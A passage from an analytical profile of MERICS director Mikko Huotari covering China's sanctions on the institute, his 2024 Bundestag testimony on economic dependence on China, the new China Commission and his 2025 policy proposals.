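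China began to ease the sanctions in 2025. On 30 April the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, announced that China had lifted them for all current members and for the parliament's committees, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. A day later, Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) noted that MERICS and former members remained on the list. In July China also lifted its restrictions on a former member, the German Green politician Reinhard Bütikofer, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM confirms restriction removal on former EU lawmaker Reinhard Buetikofer* (2025).

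Within days, it emerged that Huotari himself had travelled to Beijing. He said that the status of the entry ban was unclear.

China has let the institute's director in at least once, but it does not appear to have announced an end to the sanctions on MERICS. OpenSanctions, an unofficial database, lists the institute among China's targets. The uncertainty is useful to Beijing, which can admit one visitor and refuse the next without announcing anything. It may discourage an analyst planning three months of interviews nearly as much as a clear ban would.

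### The case against MERICS

Chinese criticism of MERICS predates both the sanctions and Huotari's directorship. Qing Mu and Zhang claimed in 2018 that about 80% of the institute's articles on China between 2013 and March 2017 had been negative. They wrote that the share of slanted, negative articles fell to around half after Global Times ran a full-page attack on the institute. They also suggested that the founding director, Sebastian Heilmann, was leaving because the foundation had lost confidence in him.

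These claims are weak as they stand. Qing Mu and Zhang did not explain how they had classified the articles, and a high share of negative findings does not prove bias. A fair institute that studied censorship and industrial subsidies would also produce many of them. Their account of Heilmann's departure came from an unnamed source, while Stiftung Mercator attributed it to personal reasons. They also had an interest in showing that their newspaper's criticism had worked.

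Some of the complaints Qing Mu and Zhang collected from German scholars deserve more attention. A China specialist in Hamburg told them that the institute's articles lacked serious argument and historical perspective, and that some read like the entertainment pages. They also cited a report in the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that older think tanks feared MERICS would monopolise expertise on China. Rivals have their own reasons to say such things, but an institute that publishes quick comments on current events will tend to produce less thorough work than a university department. An institute with far more money than its competitors can also shape a national debate even when it is wrong.

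Few of the foreign scholars who commented in 2021 supported the charge that MERICS is hostile to China. Steve Tsang, who directs the China Institute at SOAS University of London, told Quartz that nobody could reasonably see it as hostile, and suspected that its reports on sensitive subjects had provoked Beijing. Most of these scholars were defending a colleague under attack, so they were unlikely to dwell on the institute's faults. Still, its record fits their view better than the ministry's. In papers he co-wrote, Huotari had recommended joining China's development bank and found no evidence that Chinese investment harmed European jobs.

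Some also suspect that the foundation might soften the institute's work to protect its own activities in China. Stiftung Mercator has an office in Beijing, which the Chinese government could use to put pressure on it. The evidence since 2021 suggests otherwise, because the foundation went on to fund MERICS for another five years while the sanctions were in force. The accounts would not show subtler effects, such as nobody proposing a certain topic.

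### Research from a distance

The sanctions also contributed to a wider argument among German-speaking China scholars about what they should accept in return for access. Habich-Sobiegalla and Steinhardt attribute part of its momentum to China's decision to shut out European researchers, including those at MERICS. In March 2022 the political scientists Björn Alpermann and Gunter Schubert argued in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that scholars had to make "tactical compromises" to do fieldwork in China. A week later, Andreas Fulda of the University of Nottingham and four co-authors replied in the same newspaper that research on China should not be subject to censorship or self-censorship. Fulda (2022) summarised the exchange for British readers in *Researching China*.

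Both sides had a point, since scholars who avoid every forbidden subject to keep a visa may come home with interviews of little use, while those who never go have to rely on what Chinese officials choose to publish. MERICS could not choose between these positions because Beijing had already made the decision.

The institute's losses from the sanctions are difficult to measure. China's pandemic controls kept nearly all foreign researchers out until the end of 2022, so for most of the first two years MERICS was hardly worse off than its competitors. Its disadvantage became real in 2023, when other researchers could return. Tsang also pointed out that China could always have refused visas to individual researchers without sanctions.

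Much of the institute's output does not require travel. Analysts can study investment in Europe from company filings, and Chinese regulations from government websites. The article on export controls relied on a published Chinese paper that is no longer publicly accessible. A few conversations in Beijing might help to establish whether that paper reflected government plans or only its authors' opinions. Without such conversations, an analyst has to infer intentions from documents, and may mistake an ambitious adviser's proposal for policy or miss a policy that nobody has written down.

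Una Bērziņa-Čerenkova, who heads the China Studies Centre at Riga Stradins University, was about to begin a short fellowship at MERICS when China announced the sanctions. She feared that she might not be able to return to the country, which she had been visiting for 17 years. She told Quartz that she had gone there to do fieldwork, see friends and argue with people, and that this had helped her explain China in Europe without losing the nuance.

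## Advice to the German parliament and positions on China policy

The German-Chinese Dialogue Forum, which Huotari joined in 2019, brings together people from politics, business, research and culture in the two countries. It has no power over policy, and the sanctions of March 2021 must have made it harder for him to take part, at least in meetings in China. His advice to the German parliament is easier to trace, because the Bundestag publishes transcripts of its public hearings.

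### The hearing of April 2024

On 10 April 2024, shortly before Chancellor Olaf Scholz was due to travel to Beijing, the Bundestag's economic committee held a hearing on China policy. It concerned a motion from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, for a commission to review security-relevant economic relations with China. Huotari was one of six experts at the hearing and had been invited by Scholz's party, the Social Democrats (SPD). The committee allowed no opening statements and three minutes for each question and answer, so his testimony in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 72. Sitzung* (2024) consists of four short replies.

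Huotari first cited an estimate by Rhodium that 85% of economic ties with China can be unproblematic. He saw no need to act on consumer goods that create no strategic dependence. He wanted German exports to China to stop falling and thought investment in both directions was good in principle. He thought governments should look closely only at a limited area that matters for security, including certain raw materials.

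The estimate is a good answer to anyone who confuses de-risking with decoupling, but a share of all economic ties is a poor guide to how much damage cutting some of them could do. A car factory may spend very little on magnets and still have to stop production without them. The Left party made a similar point two years later in questions printed with the federal government's reply, *Stand des De-Riskings von China und des Ausbaus einer zukunftsfähigen Kooperation* (2026). The party wrote that only about 3% of German imports counted as critical, but that some central areas had few or no other suppliers.

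Huotari's main criticism concerned the government's promise, in its 2023 China Strategy, to analyse critical dependencies continuously. He said ministries had built up staff and awareness, but nobody could claim "in good conscience" that Germany had an integrated way of analysing and dealing with these dependencies. He asked whether any committee member could say if dependence on Chinese raw materials had improved over the past two years. He also doubted they could name the 10 to 15 strategic goods whose supply Germany had to secure.

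Thomas König of the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) agreed that only isolated studies existed. Friedolin Strack of the Federation of German Industries (BDI) was more positive, noting that the government was setting up a raw materials fund and that some companies were accepting higher costs to move supply chains away from China. He also cited a 2023 study, co-written by MERICS, which found that German companies paid for nearly all their new investment in China out of profits made there.

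Strack's examples show that companies were reacting, but Huotari wanted to know whether the government could tell if the country as a whole had become less exposed. Strack said this is hard to find out because data on companies' weak points are commercially sensitive. He opposed forcing firms to publish the data, since their European rivals would read them too.

Huotari was firmest on electric cars. The European Commission was investigating Chinese subsidies for them, while German carmakers were pressing their own interests on the Chancellery. He told the committee that the carmakers' interests and the European process were diverging, and that he would put the latter first. He said Europe had been divided over Chinese solar panels ten years earlier and should not repeat this. Strack supported this approach more strongly than one might expect from an industry lobbyist. He wanted the EU to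 use its anti-subsidy instruments consistently and accept the costs if another country retaliated.

The government did not take this advice. In October 2024 Germany voted against extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and the EU introduced them anyway. Huotari's position is costly for Germany, because its carmakers have more to lose from Chinese retaliation than most other European companies, while all member states share the benefit of acting together. But if each government protects its most exposed industry, the EU will seldom be able to use its trade instruments.

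### A forecast that held for a year

Esra Limbacher, an SPD member of the committee, called China Germany's most important trading partner. Huotari replied that he expected the United States to take China's place within one to two years, since German exports to China were clearly falling.

The United States took first place in 2024, but China regained it in 2025. According to official statistics cited by the Left party, Germany imported goods worth €170.6 billion from China that year, 8.8% more than in 2024. German exports to China fell by 9.7%. Germany's trade deficit reached €90 billion, which implies exports of roughly €81 billion.

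Huotari was therefore right about exports and about 2024, but China later returned to the top of the ranking. It could do so while buying less from Germany because the ranking adds imports and exports together. Higher American tariffs probably contributed by holding back German trade with the United States. The fall in exports he pointed out matters more than the ranking because it means Germany now depends on China more as a supplier and less as a customer.

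### The China Commission

Tilman Kuban of the CDU asked Huotari what he thought of the proposed commission. Huotari wanted the Bundestag to build up its own expertise on strategic dependencies, but he was not sure that a body devoted to China was the right solution. He suggested it could also examine dependencies regardless of country. König considered the commission unnecessary and preferred less bureaucracy and better conditions for business in Germany.

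A body whose remit named no country would be easier to defend diplomatically, and it could also look at dependence on American software or Taiwanese chips. For raw materials it might make little difference, because a neutral review would soon focus on China anyway. According to the German government, Germany got 86.5% of its high-purity raw magnesium and 75.3% of its raw tungsten from China in 2025.

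Both sides used Huotari's testimony. On 15 May 2024 the committee recommended rejecting the motion, with the votes of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Wirtschaftsausschusses* (2024) gives each party's reasons. The CDU/CSU cited his criticism of how the government was carrying out its China Strategy. The SPD, which had invited him, concluded that the committee could build the necessary expertise itself. The Greens preferred a subcommittee on trade, and the FDP objected to an unclear mandate and the cost of a secretariat.

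After the 2025 election, the CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a coalition under Friedrich Merz, and on 11 November 2025 they proposed the kind of commission that the SPD had opposed 18 months earlier. The Bundestag approved it two days later. By then China had restricted rare earth exports, showing how quickly it could throttle German industry, according to The Standard's *Germany rethinks China policy as trade squeeze exposes vulnerabilities*. The Greens and business groups wanted faster, concrete action, Table.Media's *Bundestag* (2025) reported.

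Huotari had commented on the commission proposed in the first motion, for which the parliamentary groups would have nominated 19 members and which would have had a year to propose options. Under the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Kommission zur Überprüfung der sicherheitsrelevanten Wirtschaftsbeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und China* (2025), 13 organisations each nominate one expert to the new commission. These organisations include MERICS, the BDI, the DIHK, the trade union federation and several economic research institutes. Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services attend as permanent guests and may speak.

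The mandate is broad. The experts are to examine:

- supply chains, especially for energy, raw materials and important technologies
- German exports and investments abroad, including export controls and state guarantees
- Chinese investment in critical infrastructure and security-relevant industries
- technology from untrustworthy manufacturers in critical infrastructure
- risks in research cooperation
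- how other countries, such as Japan, handle their economic relations with China

They are then supposed to agree, by consensus if possible, on options that the Bundestag could turn into laws. They report to the Bundestag once a year and to its economic committee every six months, and may keep some of their results confidential.

On 28 January 2026 the committee confirmed all 13 experts in a single show of hands, with only the Left abstaining, according to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 23. Sitzung* (2026). Huotari's membership dates from this vote. Joining was hardly a reversal of the doubts he had expressed about this kind of body in 2024, because he had always wanted the analysis and had left open what form it should take.

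The commission first met on 19 March 2026. Table.Media's *German parliament* (2026) noted that the commission was initially meeting without members of parliament and would advise the Bundestag later. The commission does not appear to have published a report yet. Counting from the first meeting, its first update to the committee was due in September 2026 and its first annual report is due in March 2027.

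Consensus may be hard to reach. Strack and König both warned in 2024 against new burdens on companies, and both their organisations now have a seat. A proposal to make companies disclose their critical suppliers, even confidentially, could easily become a recommendation that they do so voluntarily.

### A darker view in 2025

Shortly before the Merz government took office, Huotari's essay *Neue deutsche China-Politik* (2025), in the journal *Internationale Politik*, set out what the new government should do. He thought the 2023 China Strategy still described the situation reasonably well but that the pressure to act had grown immensely. He wrote that another strategy paper would help nobody.

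He described three pressures on Germany. In trade, the German and Chinese economies had long since stopped complementing each other, and subsidised Chinese overproduction was pushing European companies out of key industries. In technology, the world was dividing into separate systems. In security, China was increasing its support for Russia's war, including with drone deliveries, and Chinese espionage against German companies had become routine. He also attributed the hacking of the federal mapping agency and the CDU's headquarters to China.

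The essay is much more pessimistic than what Huotari told the committee a year earlier, when he stressed how much trade was harmless. The two views are compatible because in 2024 he was mainly discussing dependence on Chinese supplies, while the essay deals more with competition from a surge of Chinese goods. Cheap Chinese furniture, for example, creates no strategic dependence but can still bankrupt a European furniture maker, so the 85% estimate is less reassuring than it sounded. Huotari returned to the subject in October 2025 in *Schockwellen Made in China* ("Shockwaves Made in China"), an article with Jacob Gunter that MERICS lists among its external publications.

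He also warned the new government not to respond to pressure from Donald Trump by moving closer to Beijing. He wrote that anyone who still hoped for Chinese help against Moscow was deluded. Germany, he argued, should not try to keep an equal distance from China and the United States. He thought more trade and investment with China could still be in Europe's interest, but only under certain conditions, which he mostly did not specify.

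Merz made his first visit to China as chancellor in February 2026, with a business delegation of 30, according to the questions printed with the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Antrittsbesuchs des Bundeskanzlers Friedrich Merz in China* (2026). Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes-Benz took part. The visit also led to a decision to continue a dialogue on climate and industrial change. In August the Bundesregierung wrote that rivalry with China was becoming more prominent, and a large delegation alone does not show that Germany was returning to its old policy. Huotari had not specified his conditions for closer business ties, so his essay can't be used to judge whether the visit met them.

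### Chips and AI

Huotari discussed AI in the essay only as part of the competition between states, and did not address AI safety. He argued that new American rules on the high-performance chips used for AI were creating "an entirely new global power architecture". China was catching up in chips and AI, most recently with DeepSeek, a competitor of OpenAI. He expected this to speed up the separation of the world's technology systems, with Europe falling behind and getting caught between them.

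The mechanism is plausible. If American companies are barred from selling their best chips to China, Chinese AI developers have to buy domestic ones. Their money helps Chinese chipmakers improve, and engineers write more software for Chinese hardware. After a few years, switching back to American chips would be expensive even if Washington allowed it.

The American rules turned out less stable than he suggested. He probably had in mind a January 2025 rule that would have sorted most countries into groups with different access to AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

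Chinese and American hardware have nonetheless continued to separate. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. The models are separating less. The best freely downloadable ones are now Chinese, some months behind the strongest American systems, and many American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A European company can also run a Chinese model on American chips, so it does not yet have to rely entirely on one country's technology.

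In its newsletter of 26 March 2026, MERICS (2026) pointed to warnings from Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk that China's huge energy investments, above all in renewables, could give it a decisive advantage in developing AI. This was the institute's analysis, not a statement by Huotari.

### Homework

Most of the essay's proposals concern Germany and the EU, since Huotari sees China policy first of all as "homework". He thinks Germany can do little to change Chinese policy but can reduce its own weaknesses.

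Huotari wanted either the Bundestag to require a regular "resilience audit" from the government or the government to develop European benchmarks for reducing dependencies. MERICS already compares eleven European countries in this way. For magnesium, an audit would have to record China's share of imports each year, the size of German stocks and how quickly other suppliers could step in. A member of parliament could then answer the question Huotari asked the committee in 2024.

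Apart from the need for staff, the main drawbacks are that companies would have to reveal their suppliers and that a detailed public audit would show Beijing where pressure would hurt most. Part of the audit would have to stay confidential, as the China Commission's rules already allow.

The commission's annual report could come close to such an audit, but outside experts will write it, and the government has made no comparable commitment. When the Left party asked which indicators the government used to measure progress on de-risking, it named none and referred to the general introduction to its answer. It also declined to disclose its internal risk analyses. The government may therefore have better analysis than it has published, but Huotari's 2024 criticism still applies to what is public.

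He also called for a European framework to screen outbound investment in highly sensitive sectors, to close gaps in export controls and give German companies clearer guidance. Export controls apply when a company sends a sensitive machine or technical plans to China, but they may not apply when a European fund invests in a Chinese quantum computing firm and helps it recruit staff and find customers, because no controlled technology crosses the border.

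Strack had argued against such screening at the hearing. The United States introduced it largely because American venture capital funds were active in China and the government knew little about their deals. He said about 90% of German investment in China was direct investment by industrial companies, which already had to report it to the Bundesbank. German export controls also covered technology that a company sent to its own Chinese subsidiary.

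This is a strong argument against a large new authority, but it doesn't rule out a narrow review for the remaining cases. Germany already screens inbound investment. From 2020 to 2025 the government reviewed 183 investments involving Chinese companies or investors and prohibited five, none of them after 2022. It attached conditions to 23 others, and investors gave up on 17. An outbound system would probably also examine many harmless deals to stop very few, though it might deter investors from proposing some risky ones.

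In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, but it did not create a power to block such investments. The China Commission's mandate includes German investments abroad but does not mention screening, so Huotari would have to raise the subject himself.

One of his smaller proposals, that the next parliament finally pass a law to protect critical infrastructure, has made more progress. The economic committee backed the government's bill at the same meeting where the China Commission's members were confirmed. This owes little to his essay, because an EU directive already required such a law.

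He also asked for continued investment in expertise on China. The advice is reasonable, but MERICS benefits from it directly. When the Left party asked whether Germany needed more research on China, the German government cited its funding of MERICS as an example of what it was already doing.

### From G7 to G11

The essay's most ambitious proposal is to enlarge the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies, to a G11. Australia, India and South Korea would join, and the EU, which already attends, would get its own seat. Huotari thought such a group could help secure critical raw materials and run joint technology projects. It would also reflect how closely supply chains and security now connect Europe with the Indo-Pacific.

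He acknowledged obstacles to the enlargement. Washington might see it as a dilution of American power, although in 2020 Trump had suggested a G11 that included Russia. India avoids committing to any one camp, South Korea has a delicate relationship with China, and few governments want a stronger EU.

A larger group would also find it harder to agree. The G7 has no treaty or staff of its own and depends on its members wanting roughly the same things. India doesn't share the G7's aims on Russia, and has kept buying Russian oil throughout the war. A G11 might therefore produce weaker statements on Russia in return for broader cooperation on minerals.

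In August 2026 the German government still said it coordinated on China with the EU, the G7 and NATO. Some of the cooperation Huotari wanted has come about without a new group. In January 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, told the economic committee that the trade agreement with India was an important signal at a time when old partners were falling away. Such agreements take years to negotiate, but unlike a G11 they don't need US consent.
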